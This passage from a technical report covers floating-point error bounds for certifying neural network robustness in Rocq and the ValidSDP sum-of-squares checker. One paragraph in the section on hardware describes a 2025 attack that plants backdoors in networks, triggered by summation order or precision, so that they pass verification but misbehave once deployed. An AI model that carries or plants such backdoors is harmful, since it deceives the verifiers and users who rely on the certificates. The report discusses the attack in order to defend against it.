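The relative error $u$ is $2^{-24}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. The absolute error η matters only for results very close to zero. It is at most $2^{-150}$ for multiplication and always 0 for addition.

A layer computes sums of $n$ products. Each product goes through one multiplication and at most $n - 1$ additions, so it picks up at most $n$ relative errors, which together come to no more than

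$$\gamma_n = (1+u)^n - 1 \approx nu.$$

For the 784 inputs of an MNIST image, $\gamma_n$ is about $4.7 \times 10^{-5}$. The rounded layer therefore behaves like an exact layer with slightly different weights: $\text{fl}(Wh) = (W + \Delta W)h$ plus a tiny absolute error, where each entry of $\Delta W$ is at most $\gamma_n$ times the corresponding entry of $W$ in absolute value. *LAProof*, by Kellison, Appel and colleagues, proves this bound in Rocq, assuming only an existing formal specification of the floating-point standard. Murray's proof builds on their library.

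Let $h_\ell$ be the exact activations after layer ℓ and $\hat h_\ell$ the floating-point ones. The theorem needs a number $D_\ell$ with $\|\hat h_\ell - h_\ell\| \le D_\ell$ for every input in the ball of radius ε around $x$. It also needs a bound $r_\ell$ on the size of the exact activations, which for ReLU networks is

$$r_0 = \|x\| + \varepsilon,\qquad r_\ell = \|W_\ell\|\,r_{\ell-1} + \|b_\ell\|.$$

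The error after layer ℓ has two parts. The layer stretches the error it receives by at most $\|W_\ell\|$, and it adds rounding errors of its own. The new errors are proportional to the floating-point activations coming in, whose length is at most $r_{\ell-1} + D_{\ell-1}$. The ReLU introduces no rounding and never widens a gap. Collecting terms gives

$$D_0 = 0,\qquad D_\ell = \alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1} + \beta_\ell,$$

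$$\alpha_\ell = \|W_\ell\| + \kappa\,\||W_\ell|\|,\qquad \beta_\ell = \kappa\,\||W_\ell|\|\,r_{\ell-1} + u\|b_\ell\| + \tau_\ell.$$

The factor $\kappa = (1+u)^{n+1} - 1$ covers the $n$ roundings of a product and one more for adding the bias, and $\tau_\ell$ is the small absolute part of the error. The matrix $|W_\ell|$ is $W_\ell$ with every weight replaced by its absolute value. It appears because large positive and negative products can cancel in a sum without their rounding errors cancelling.

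In the two-layer example from the Dafny section, $W_1$ has norm 3 and only positive entries, and the input is (1, 0) with ε = 0.1. Each neuron has two inputs, so κ is about $3u$ and $D_1 \approx 3u \times 3 \times 1.1 = 9.9u$. In 32-bit arithmetic that is about $6 \times 10^{-7}$.

### Ruling out overflow

The rounding model fails when a result exceeds the largest number in the format, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ in 32 bits and 65,504 in 16 bits. This can happen even when the exact final answer is small, because a partial sum can overflow before later terms would have reduced it.

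Murray therefore bounds the sum of the absolute values of the products. By Cauchy–Schwarz, no neuron in layer ℓ can exceed

$$S_\ell = \max_i \|w_i\|\,(r_{\ell-1} + D_{\ell-1}),$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th row of $W_\ell$. The layer is safe if $S_\ell(1 + \gamma_n)$, plus the largest bias and a tiny absolute term, is below the format's maximum. A second condition says that no single product may overflow, but this follows from the first.

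$D_\ell$ is valid only if layer ℓ doesn't overflow, but the overflow check for that layer uses only $D_{\ell-1}$, so the argument isn't circular. The certifier starts from $D_0 = 0$ and goes through the layers in order, checking each one for overflow and then computing its $D_\ell$.

### Why the certificate pays for rounding twice

Let $m_{ij}$ be the exact margin of class $i$ over class $j$ and $\hat m_{ij}$ the difference between the two floating-point scores. With $D$ and $r$ as the bounds for the last hidden layer and $w_i$, $w_j$ as the rows of the last weight matrix, the two margins differ by at most

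$$E = \left(\|w_i - w_j\| + \kappa\,\||w_i| + |w_j|\|\right)D + \kappa\,\||w_i| + |w_j|\|\,r$$

plus small terms for biases and underflow. The rounding terms contain the sum of the two rows' absolute values because the network rounds the two scores separately, and the errors may point in opposite directions.

The certifier can observe $\hat m_{ij}(x)$ and needs to show that $\hat m_{ij}(x') > 0$ for every 32-bit input $x'$ in the ball. Only the exact margin has a useful Lipschitz constant, so the proof crosses from floating-point to exact arithmetic at $x'$, moves to $x$, and crosses back:

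$$\begin{aligned}
\hat m_{ij}(x') &\ge m_{ij}(x') - E_{\text{ball}}\\
&\ge m_{ij}(x) - \varepsilon L_{ij} - E_{\text{ball}}\\
&\ge \hat m_{ij}(x) - E_{\text{centre}} - \varepsilon L_{ij} - E_{\text{ball}}.
\end{aligned}$$

Each crossing between the real and floating-point networks requires one error bound. $E_{\text{ball}}$ has to hold throughout the ball, while $E_{\text{centre}}$ only has to hold at $x$, so the recurrence for $E_{\text{centre}}$ starts from $\|x\|$ instead of $\|x\| + \varepsilon$. The Rocq theorem is that if the last line is positive for every other class $j$ and the overflow checks pass, then for every representable input in the ball, the floating-point network runs without overflow and outputs class $i$.

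The one-input network above shows why both terms are necessary. At 0.125 the observed margin was right and the error occurred at $x'$, but at 0.07 the observed margin was wrong. Each $E$ for that network is about 0.25, mostly because the recurrence multiplies $u$ by numbers near $2^{20}$. A margin would have to exceed ε + 0.5 to pass, so the new test rejects both false certificates.

For the two-layer example, which has no biases, $E_{\text{ball}}$ is about $99u$ and $E_{\text{centre}}$ is about $90u$. Their sum is $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ in 32-bit arithmetic, and the slack is 0.5. In 16-bit arithmetic the sum rises to about 0.09, which is still within the slack for this network of two layers and two inputs.

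### Measuring the error instead of bounding it

The recurrence assumes the worst at every layer, and real errors are usually much smaller. Before deployment, an engineer can run the same weights in 64-bit arithmetic and compare. If $\tilde h$ is the last hidden layer's 64-bit output at $x$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|\hat h - h\| \le \|\hat h - \tilde h\| + \tilde D.$$

The first term on the right is a measurement. The second is the recurrence's bound for 64-bit arithmetic, where $u$ is about 500 million times smaller than in 32-bit arithmetic. The result is still a proved bound because every 32-bit weight is also a 64-bit number, so both runs use the same network.

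A measurement at $x$ can't replace $E_{\text{ball}}$, which covers inputs nobody has run, but it can reduce the $r_\ell$ used to compute it. The length of the exact activations anywhere in the ball is at most the measured length at $x$, plus ε times the product of the norms of the layers so far, plus $\tilde D_\ell$. This bound is often far below the worst-case bound, which assumes that every layer stretches its whole input as much as it can.

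### Matrix norms without exact fractions

All these bounds need upper bounds on $\|W_\ell\|$ and $\||W_\ell|\|$. Murray gets them by Gram iteration, as in the Dafny program, but runs the expensive step, the product $A^{\mathsf T}A$, in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic and bounds its error with the same $\gamma$. If $A$ has $p$ rows and $F$ is an upper bound on its Frobenius norm, the computed product is off by at most

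$$\xi = \gamma_p F^2$$

in Frobenius norm, plus a tiny absolute term. For $p = 3072$, $\gamma_p$ is about $3.4 \times 10^{-13}$.

The rest of a step is as before, with $c$ as the scale factor, $T$ as the rounded matrix and $t$ as a bound on what the rounding removed:

$$\|A\| \le \sqrt{c\left(\|T\| + t + \xi/c\right)}.$$

Only the last term is new. The bookkeeping stays in exact fractions, which takes little compute because the work grows with the square of the matrix's width rather than the cube. If a product overflows, the program certifies nothing. Computing the CIFAR-10 norms now takes 19.5 seconds instead of 19 hours, and on the three image classifiers the results agree with the exact-fraction bounds to within $3.5 \times 10^{-11}$, relative to each norm.

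### What soundness costs

The new certifier rejected every counterexample from both searches. To measure how many valid certificates it fails to issue, Murray added three classifiers to the three from the Dafny evaluation. The added classifiers are for HIGGS, a two-class particle physics task with 28 input features, and two EMNIST tasks, which involve handwritten characters in 62 and 47 classes. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that a 32-bit network classifies correctly and the certifier certifies.

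| | Exact-arithmetic test | Rounding included | With 64-bit measurement | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 2.0–5.3 ms |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 3.8–9.0 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 5.7–14.3 ms |
| HIGGS | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 | 4.1–13.9 ms |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 3.5–8.0 ms |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 7.7–16.4 ms |

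The shorter time is without measurements and the longer one with them, on a laptop processor.

CIFAR-10 loses more than half its certificates before the measurement because its input vectors are long compared with ε. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers but loses less than one percentage point, so network size doesn't explain the loss. The rounding terms grow roughly with $\|x\|$ and the Lipschitz term with ε, and both are multiplied by the same layer norms. The ratio $r_0/\varepsilon$ averages 35 for the EMNIST network and 207 for CIFAR-10, whose images have more pixels and a smaller certified radius. On average, the rounding terms are 8% of the Lipschitz term for EMNIST and 109% for CIFAR-10.

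Width has a smaller effect. As the hidden layers of the HIGGS network grow from 128 to 1,024 neurons, the loss of certified inputs rises from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. The measurement recovers about four-fifths of that loss.

The loss from accounting for rounding is zero on every network in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the certifier proves nothing. With $u = 2^{-11}$, $nu$ for the first CIFAR-10 layer is 1.5, so the error bound on a sum exceeds the sum of the absolute values of its terms, and the certifier does not run. This is a serious limitation because rounding does the most harm in low-precision formats. Some accelerators multiply in 16 bits and add in 32, which would allow much tighter bounds, but Murray leaves that to future work.

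### Comparison with ERAN

ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zürich, also accounts for floating-point execution. Its GPUPoly component propagates linear bounds much as CROWN does and widens them to allow for the network's rounding. The version shipped for 32-bit networks also runs its own analysis in 32 bits, and it proved almost nothing on four of the five image classifiers. Murray therefore modified the 64-bit version to allow for 32-bit rounding in each multiplication. The modified version still omits the 32-bit rounding of additions, which favours GPUPoly.

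| | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, 32-bit | Share kept by GPUPoly | Share kept by Murray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 96.73 | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 17.49 | 35.4% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 7.3% | 76.6% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46 | 52.13 | 70.0% | 99.5% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54 | 0.69 | 1.3% | 98.3% |

GPUPoly adds a rounding allowance to every product, and these allowances compound as it substitutes bounds back through the layers. Murray's method instead adds a single error term to the final margin. GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a data-centre GPU.

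Each tool has an advantage in this comparison, though. All of these networks were trained to have small Lipschitz constants, which favors Murray's test, while GPUPoly had the easier task of certifying a box that fits inside Murray's ball. The shares kept are more informative than the absolute figures because they compare each tool with its own result in exact arithmetic.

Another approach translates the network into C and checks it with a program verifier that models floating-point operations. The networks in the benchmark from *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) have up to 170,000 parameters, fewer than Murray's smallest image classifier. Murray notes that the program verifiers solve few of the benchmark's problems.

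### What Rocq proves and what runs

Murray proved in Rocq the error recurrence, the overflow conditions, the certification condition, both uses of the 64-bit measurement and the floating-point Gram iteration. The proofs never define the operator norm. They assume that a function exists with nine properties:

- it is never negative, and it is 0 for the zero matrix;
- $\|Av\| \le \|A\|\,\|v\|$, $\|A + B\| \le \|A\| + \|B\|$, and $\|cA\| = c\|A\|$ for $c \ge 0$;
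- $\|A\| \le \|B\|$ whenever each entry of $A$ is at most the corresponding entry of $B$ in absolute value;
- $\|A\| \le \|A\|_F$, $\|A^{\mathsf T}A\| = \|A\|^2$ and $\|A^{\mathsf T}\| = \|A\|$.

All nine axioms are textbook facts. The least familiar, the comparison of entries, has a short proof: no entry of $Av$ can exceed the corresponding entry of $B|v|$, so $\|Av\| \le \|B\|\,\|v\|$. Rocq's command for listing assumptions shows only these axioms and six from its standard library. The Dafny certifier also assumes some standard facts instead of proving them.

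The program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Its exact-arithmetic part reproduces the Dafny program's outputs on the three image classifiers, which is good evidence that this part is correct. For the floating-point part, Murray relies on careful auditing and on the rejected counterexamples. This reverses the Dafny certifier's trade-off, since the theorem is now about the actual network but the program that applies it is unverified. Murray says the remaining step is to extract a verified program from the proofs. Kellison and colleagues took a comparable step on a small scale by proving that a C function for multiplying sparse matrices computes exactly what their Rocq model does.

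### The machine underneath

The theorem assumes that the hardware and software follow the floating-point standard. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces the very smallest results with zero in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, which the standard model doesn't allow. The experiments therefore used a plain NumPy program that carries out one operation at a time. Murray also worked out on paper that covering TensorFlow's behaviour only requires larger values for the tiny absolute terms, but the Rocq proof doesn't include this extension. George and colleagues must likewise assume that the hardware matches TorchLean's 32-bit model.

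The order of additions also affects the result. Slides by Continental (2026), the car parts maker, give an example. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding $2^{53}$, 1 and 1 from left to right gives $2^{53}$, because each 1 is lost to rounding. Adding the two 1s first gives $2^{53} + 2$. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic in the second order gets $[2^{53}+2,\, 2^{53}+2]$, which doesn't contain $2^{53}$. Processors and GPUs add in different orders, so a verifier that is sound for one machine can be unsound for another.

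Attila Szász and colleagues turned this into an attack in 2025. As Murray describes it, they planted backdoors triggered by the execution environment, such as its summation order or precision, rather than by a particular input. The network behaves well in the environment the verifier models but badly in the one where it is deployed. The Continental slides, which follow up on this work, report a verifier that handles different summation orders and bounds these backdoors, with a publication in preparation.

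Murray's error bound can also be proved on paper for every summation order, because each product goes through at most $n$ roundings regardless of the order. The Rocq proof covers only the left-to-right order that LAProof uses. Neither proof covers methods such as Winograd's, which also rearrange the multiplications.

Marabou and α,β-CROWN assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations, so their answers are open to the same objection. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) at least makes the assumption visible by redesigning the query language that VNN-COMP entrants use. The first version gave users no way to state which kind of numbers a query was about. In the new version, every input and output has a numeric type, and users can explicitly query the real-valued network instead. The precise meaning of a 32-bit query still depends on ONNX, the standard file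 format for networks, which has no formal semantics yet.

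## Sums of squares from approximate solvers: ValidSDP in Rocq

Roux gives two examples of false loop invariants produced by a numerical solver. The first is SDPT3's polynomial from the start of the report, which became negative on one run even though the solver's error measures were below $10^{-8}$.

The second comes from a 2015 paper by Adjé, Garoche and Magron. Their program starts in a small box and, at each pass, applies one of two cubic updates, depending on whether the state lies in the unit disc. The proposed invariant is that a polynomial of degree 6, with 28 coefficients, never becomes negative. At (1.5, −0.5) the polynomial is about 0.19, so this point belongs to the claimed set. The update outside the disc is

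$$x_1 \leftarrow 0.5x_1^3 + 0.4x_2^2,\qquad x_2 \leftarrow -0.6x_1^2 + 0.3x_2^2,$$

with the old values on the right-hand sides. One pass leads to (1.79, −1.28), where the polynomial is still positive, and a second to (3.51, −1.43), where it is about −11. This doesn't show that the program ever gets to (1.5, −0.5) from its starting box, but the proof by induction fails because the set isn't closed under the update. A different polynomial, of degree 8, does give a valid invariant for this program.

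### From a polynomial to a matrix

Proving an invariant reduces to proving that certain polynomials are never negative. If the claimed set is $p(x) \ge 0$ and one pass maps $x$ to $f(x)$, it is enough that $p(f(x)) - p(x)$ is never negative. Writing this difference as a sum of squares proves it, and finding the squares amounts to finding a matrix.

Let $z$ be a vector that lists monomials, such as $(1, x_1, x_2, x_1x_2, \dots)$. Any polynomial of degree $2d$ can take the form

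$$p = z^{\mathsf T} Q z,$$

where $z$ contains the monomials up to degree $d$ and $Q$ is a symmetric matrix of numbers, called a Gram matrix of $p$. A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite, written $Q \succeq 0$, if $v^{\mathsf T}Qv \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. Such a matrix always factors as $Q = L^{\mathsf T}L$. Then $p = \|Lz\|^2$, which is the sum of the squares of the entries of $Lz$. Conversely, every sum of squares comes from a positive semidefinite Gram matrix.

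Roux's example is

$$p = 2x_1^4 + 2x_1^3x_2 - x_1^2x_2^2 + 5x_2^4.$$

Every term has degree 4, so $z = (x_1^2,\ x_2^2,\ x_1x_2)$ is enough. Matching coefficients fixes most of $Q$, but $x_1^2x_2^2$ is both $x_1^2$ times $x_2^2$ and the square of $x_1x_2$, which leaves one number $t$ free:

$$Q(t) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & t & 1 \\ t & 5 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & -1-2t \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every value of $t$ gives the same polynomial, but only some give squares:

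- $t = 1$ is a bad choice. The last diagonal entry is −3, so $v = (0,0,1)$ gives $v^{\mathsf T}Qv = -3$.
- $t = -3$ is Roux's good matrix. It gives $p = \tfrac12(2x_1^2 - 3x_2^2 + x_1x_2)^2 + \tfrac12(x_2^2 + 3x_1x_2)^2$.
- $t = -2$ also works, with $p = 2(x_1^2 - x_2^2 + \tfrac12x_1x_2)^2 + 3(x_2^2 + \tfrac13x_1x_2)^2 + \tfrac{13}{6}x_1^2x_2^2$.

Semidefinite programming (SDP) is the search for a positive semidefinite matrix whose entries satisfy given linear equations, often while minimising a linear function of those entries. The polynomial can also have unknown coefficients, as long as they enter the equations linearly, so a solver can search for an invariant or a multiplier at the same time as the squares that justify it.

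### Why the solver stops short

In the example, $Q(t) \succeq 0$ exactly when $-3 \le t \le (5-\sqrt{65})/4 \approx -0.766$. To find the largest valid $t$ exactly, a solver would have to return an irrational number, even though $p$ has integer coefficients.

Linear problems don't have this difficulty. Linear constraints define a region with flat sides and finitely many corners, and the simplex algorithm, which Marabou uses, can reach the best corner in finitely many steps. The region for a semidefinite problem usually has a curved boundary, and no equivalent of simplex exists, so SDP solvers use interior-point methods. Most start from a positive semidefinite matrix that violates the equations, such as the identity, and repeatedly reduce the violation while keeping the matrix positive semidefinite. They stop when the violation falls below a threshold.

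When the equations have coefficients around 1, the solver's solution typically violates them by about $10^{-8}$, roughly 100 million times the relative rounding error of one floating-point operation. *ValidSDP* (Martin-Dorel and Roux, 2023) also attributes inaccuracy to problems without slack and to problems whose solutions are very sensitive to small changes in the data.

A solver can accept a badly false claim with a violation of this size. For $x^2 - 10^{-9}x^4$ with $z = (x, x^2)$, the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0 is positive semidefinite and matches the polynomial's coefficients to within $10^{-9}$. A solver with a threshold of $10^{-8}$ could therefore accept it as evidence that the polynomial is nonnegative, although the polynomial equals −90 billion at $x = 10^5$.

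### Turning an approximate matrix into a proof

The validation method accepts that $Q$ is slightly wrong and asks whether some exact solution must lie nearby. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between a coefficient of $p$ and the same coefficient of $z^{\mathsf T}Qz$. Then there is a correction matrix $E$, with no entry larger than $\delta$ in absolute value, such that

$$p = z^{\mathsf T}(Q+E)z.$$

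Dividing each coefficient's error equally among the matrix entries that contribute to it gives $E$. In the example, the two copies of $t$ and the last diagonal entry contribute to $x_1^2x_2^2$, so an error of 0.003 in that coefficient changes each of the three entries by 0.001.

If $Q + E \succeq 0$, then $p$ is a sum of squares. The checker doesn't need to compute $E$, because for an $s \times s$ matrix it is enough that $Q - s\delta I \succeq 0$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. For any vector $v$,

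$$|v^{\mathsf T}Ev| \;\le\; \delta\Big(\sum_i |v_i|\Big)^2 \;\le\; s\delta\,\|v\|^2.$$

The second step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It follows that $v^{\mathsf T}(Q+E)v \ge v^{\mathsf T}(Q - s\delta I)v \ge 0$.

Suppose the solver returns $Q(-2)$ with 2.001 in place of 2 and 4.999 in place of 5. Then $\delta = 0.001$ and $s\delta = 0.003$. For the exact matrix $Q(-2)$, $v^{\mathsf T}Qv$ is at least $0.65\,\|v\|^2$, so subtracting 0.003 from the diagonal leaves the matrix positive definite. By contrast, the check correctly fails for $x^2 - 10^{-9}x^4$, because subtracting $2\times10^{-9}$ makes the zero on the diagonal negative.

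The remaining task is to test whether a matrix is positive semidefinite. Cholesky factorisation tries to write a matrix $M$ as $R^{\mathsf T}R$, where $R$ has zeros below the diagonal, and computes the entries of $R$ one at a time:

$$R_{jj} = \sqrt{M_{jj} - \sum_{k<j} R_{kj}^2},\qquad R_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij} - \sum_{k<i} R_{ki}R_{kj}}{R_{ii}}\quad (i<j).$$

For $Q(-2)$, the numbers under the three square roots are 2, 3 and 13/6, which are also the coefficients of the three squares above. For $Q(1)$, they are 2, 4.5 and about −3.56, so the factorisation fails at the last step. In exact arithmetic, the factorisation succeeds with a nonzero diagonal if and only if $M$ is positive definite, meaning $v^{\mathsf T}Mv > 0$ for every nonzero $v$.

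In floating-point arithmetic, the factorisation can succeed on a matrix that isn't positive semidefinite. A theorem that Rump published in 2006 corrects for this. If the floating-point factorisation of $M - cI$ succeeds, then $M$ is positive definite, provided that

$$c \;\ge\; \frac{(s+1)u}{1-(s+1)u}\,\text{tr}(M) + 4s\left(2(s+1) + \max_i M_{ii}\right)\eta.$$

Here $\text{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries, $u = 2^{-53}$ is the relative rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic, and $\eta = 2^{-1075}$ covers results very close to zero. For matrices with up to 1,000 rows and entries around 1, $c$ is at most about $10^{-10}$, while $s\delta$ is about $1000 \times 10^{-8} = 10^{-5}$. The correction for the checker's rounding is therefore about 100,000 times smaller than the correction for the solver's early stop.

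The whole method has three steps:

1. Check that every monomial of $p$ is a product of two entries of $z$.
2. Compute an upper bound on $\delta$ from $p$, $z$ and $Q$. The solver's own figure is no use here because it comes from unverified floating-point code.
3. Subtract $s\delta + c$ from the diagonal of $Q$ and run the floating-point factorisation.

The last step accounts for most of the operations. Their number is proportional to $s^3$, which is still small compared with the solver's search. According to Roux, the Matlab toolbox Yalmip offers a similar check, but it is unsound because it ignores its own rounding errors.

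### Staying away from the boundary

The method fails on $Q(-3)$, although this matrix gives a valid sum of squares. The vector $v = (5, 3, -1)$ gives $v^{\mathsf T}Q(-3)v = 0$, so subtracting any positive amount from the diagonal makes this product negative. $Q(-3)$ lies on the boundary of the set of positive semidefinite matrices, and a solver that minimises some quantity tends to return a matrix on this boundary. For example, minimising $t$ gives $t = -3$.

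Roux's remedy is to have the solver search for a matrix with $Q - s\delta I \succeq 0$. Although $\delta$ depends on the solver's answer, the known error threshold at which the solver stops gives a usable estimate in advance. If the estimate is wrong, the check may fail, but it can't accept a false inequality, because step 2 measures $\delta$ again. Without this padding, the method often fails in practice.

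### The Rocq tactic

A tactic is a command that constructs part of a proof. According to the ValidSDP documentation, the `validsdp` tactic accepts inequalities between polynomials with real variables and rational constants, and can take other such inequalities as hypotheses. Another tactic, `posdef_check`, proves that a matrix is positive definite.

Martin-Dorel and Roux (2017), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, describe how the main tactic works. It first converts the inequality into a data structure that a program can read. About 300 lines of OCaml pass this to a library called OSDP, which sets up the semidefinite problem and calls an ordinary solver such as CSDP, SDPA or Mosek. The monomials $z$ and the matrix $Q$ come back as the certificate, and Rocq runs a checking function on them. The correctness theorem has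 the same form as the toy one for quadratics earlier in the report:

$$\text{check}(p, z, Q) = \text{true} \;\Rightarrow\; p(x) \ge 0 \text{ for all real } x.$$

A user can therefore swap solvers or add shortcuts to OSDP without endangering any proof.

The proof that the checker is correct takes 13,600 lines of Rocq. The Cholesky part takes 5,100 of those, compared with six pages on paper. Part of the difficulty is that definitions convenient for proofs are poor for computing. In MathComp, the library of formal mathematics that ValidSDP uses, most functions on matrices can't be evaluated. Natural numbers are a simpler example of the same problem. Rocq's original type builds 42 by adding one to zero 42 times, which suits induction but makes arithmetic very slow. Binary numbers are much faster but harder to reason about.

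ValidSDP resolves this with data refinement. Martin-Dorel and Roux wrote each algorithm once, without fixing the types that represent numbers and matrices. They then proved it correct for types that suit proofs, and separately proved that types that compute quickly give corresponding results. In the fast version, matrices are lists of lists, polynomials are search trees that map monomials to coefficients, and the entries of $Q$ are floating-point numbers. The coefficients of $p$ stay exact fractions. Step 2 also uses exact fractions, since it involves little computation.

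### Processor arithmetic inside a proof assistant

In 2017 Rocq had no floating-point numbers of its own, so the checker simulated them with integers, at about a thousandth of the processor's speed. According to Martin-Dorel in *Hardware floating-point computations in Coq*, Rocq gained native floating-point numbers in 2019, six years after it gained 63-bit machine integers. Since then, it has been able to pass an addition or a square root on 64-bit floating-point numbers directly to the processor.

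Running additions on the processor can show that $1.0 + 2.0$ equals $2.0 + 1.0$, but not that $x + y = y + x$ for all floating-point numbers, because there are too many pairs to run. Rocq therefore also contains a slow definition of each operation in terms of integers, and an axiom states that the hardware operation agrees with it. Flocq, a Rocq library about floating-point arithmetic, proves that the slow operation returns the exact real result, rounded, unless it overflows. The error analysis behind Rump's theorem can start from this result.

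The axioms must hold exactly, even for special floating-point values. The standard treats −0 and +0 as equal, although dividing 1 by them gives −∞ and +∞. If Rocq's kernel also treated them as equal, a user could prove −∞ = +∞ and from that anything else, so the kernel distinguishes them. It treats all "not a number" results, whose exact bits can vary between processors, as a single value.

Roux lists four soundness bugs found in the first few years. Two were typing mistakes in the specification. The other two came from how OCaml, the language Rocq is written in, stores arrays of floating-point numbers, and one of these allowed a proof of False. Rocq's developers have fixed all four. Hardware arithmetic enlarges the trusted base, but it also removes much of the reason to use Rocq's other fast option, `native_compute`, which compiles the checker to machine code and so requires trust in the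 OCaml compiler.

The table gives average times for `posdef_check` on matrices from ValidSDP's test suite. The virtual machine is Rocq's standard way to run large computations.

| Rows in the matrix | Virtual machine, emulated | Virtual machine, hardware | Machine code, emulated | Machine code, hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.45 s | 0.11 s | 1.03 s | 0.67 s |
| 200 | 10.7 s | 0.56 s | 3.2 s | 0.84 s |
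| 400 | 89.3 s | 4.1 s | 21.7 s | 1.6 s |

At 400 rows, hardware arithmetic makes the virtual machine almost 22 times faster. Roux's rough estimates for individual operations are higher, at 148 times faster for addition and 243 times for multiplication. The overall gain is smaller because the program now spends most of its time going through lists, which Rocq's newer arrays could speed up. In Roux's 2025 demonstration, the tactic takes 0.46 seconds to prove that a polynomial in three variables, more than 80 lines long when written out, is never negative.

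### Intervals as an alternative

Hardware arithmetic also sped up CoqInterval, a Rocq library whose `interval` tactic proves bounds in a different way. It encloses each real number between two floating-point numbers and computes with the enclosures, so it needs no solver and no certificate. It handles functions such as sine and the exponential, which `validsdp` does not. A related tactic proves that

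$$\left|\int_0^8 \sin(t + e^t)\,dt - 0.3474\right| \le 0.1$$

in 3.7 seconds with hardware arithmetic, compared with 32.7 seconds with emulated 30-bit arithmetic. Martin-Dorel, Melquiond and Roux (2023), in *Enabling Floating-Point Arithmetic in the Coq Proof Assistant*, report a speedup of at least ten times for both libraries.

The weakness of intervals is that they lose track of how quantities depend on each other, as they did for the small classifier in the TorchLean section. For $x^2 - x + \tfrac3{10}$ on [0, 1], plain interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of $0 - 1 + \tfrac3{10} = -0.7$, although the true minimum is 0.05. Splitting the range helps. On a piece from $l$ to $l + w$, the lower bound is

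$$l^2 - (l+w) + \tfrac3{10} = \left(l-\tfrac12\right)^2 + \tfrac1{20} - w,$$

which is positive once $w$ is below the slack of 1/20, so 21 equal pieces are enough. But cutting each of six variables into 21 pieces would produce about 86 million boxes. CoqInterval reduces the number of pieces by approximating expressions with Taylor polynomials. Its authors designed it mainly for expressions in one variable, though it can also solve some problems with several.

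Rocq's hardware floating-point arithmetic only rounds to the nearest value, but the bounds of a safe enclosure must be rounded outwards. CoqInterval therefore moves each bound one floating-point number further out, which is sound but makes some enclosures slightly wider than necessary. For example, the tactic can't prove $1 + 1 \le 2$, because its upper bound for the sum is the next floating-point number above 2. Four of the library's 101 benchmark proofs fail for this reason, and users can switch back to emulated arithmetic for them.

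### Benchmarks against other tools

Martin-Dorel and Roux's 2017 comparison used 42 problems, with a limit of 900 seconds each. Seven involved bounding polynomials over a box, 17 came from Flyspeck, the project that formally verified the proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, and 18 concerned loop invariants. At least three of the 42 statements were false, including the one for the degree-6 invariant above, so a correct tool should not prove them.

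ValidSDP, still using emulated arithmetic, proved 27. NLCertify, the only other tool whose timings included a check in Rocq, proved 14. ValidSDP also proved all of those, but NLCertify was faster on nine of them. A tactic for the proof assistant PVS also proved 14, and one for HOL Light proved 17. The table shows some of the times in seconds, with a dash where a tool failed or didn't apply.

| Problem | Variables | Degree | OSDP, outside Rocq | ValidSDP | NLCertify | PVS | HOL Light |
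|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| butcher | 6 | 4 | 0.84 | 21.1 | 8.4 | 48.4 | 15.6 |
| heart | 8 | 4 | 0.99 | 38.0 | — | 131.1 | 26.2 |
| schwefel | 3 | 4 | 0.88 | 5.7 | 56.1 | 14.7 | 17.5 |
| Flyspeck 461 | 6 | 4 | 0.26 | 11.2 | 7.5 | 621.1 | 22.7 |
| Flyspeck 868 | 6 | 4 | 0.72 | 12.7 | — | — | — |
| loop invariant 5, degree 8 | 3 | 16 | 20.5 | 324.3 | — | — | — |
| loop invariant 6, degree 6 | 4 | 12 | 56.2 | 502.2 | — | — | — |

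The HOL Light times include about 11 seconds for loading its libraries. NLCertify and the tactics for PVS and HOL Light need every variable to lie in a box, so they couldn't attempt the loop invariants, and their failures there don't reflect their speed. The comparison left out problems without slack, which tools that use exact fractions can sometimes solve. It also left out CoqInterval and Micromega, a Rocq library that works in exact fractions.

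OSDP's times cover the search and an unverified version of the check. Running the check in Rocq typically made the whole process 10 to 50 times slower, mostly because of the emulated arithmetic. The times Martin-Dorel and Roux reported in 2023 are mostly shorter. The butcher problem takes 9.4 seconds instead of 21.1, and ValidSDP proves 29 of the 42 problems. One of the newly proved problems is the degree-8 invariant for Adjé, Garoche and Magron's program, which takes 83 seconds. These figures don't isolate the effect of hardware arithmetic, because OSDP's times also changed, some rising and others falling.

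### What the method cannot prove

The method can't prove inequalities without slack. One of Roux's examples is

$$y(2 + 2d - y) \le 1 + d(2+d) + x^2.$$

A person can prove this in one line by moving everything to the right, which gives $(1 + d - y)^2 + x^2 \ge 0$. ValidSDP's check fails because the two sides are equal at $d = 1$, $y = 2$, $x = 0$. If $p$ is zero at some point and $z$ is not, then $z^{\mathsf T}Qz = 0$ there for every exact Gram matrix of $p$, so all of these matrices lie on the boundary and leave no slack for the padding. The quartic in the worked example is also zero at the origin, but it doesn't have this problem because all three of its monomials are zero there too. Rounding $Q$ to exact fractions can sometimes solve problems without slack.

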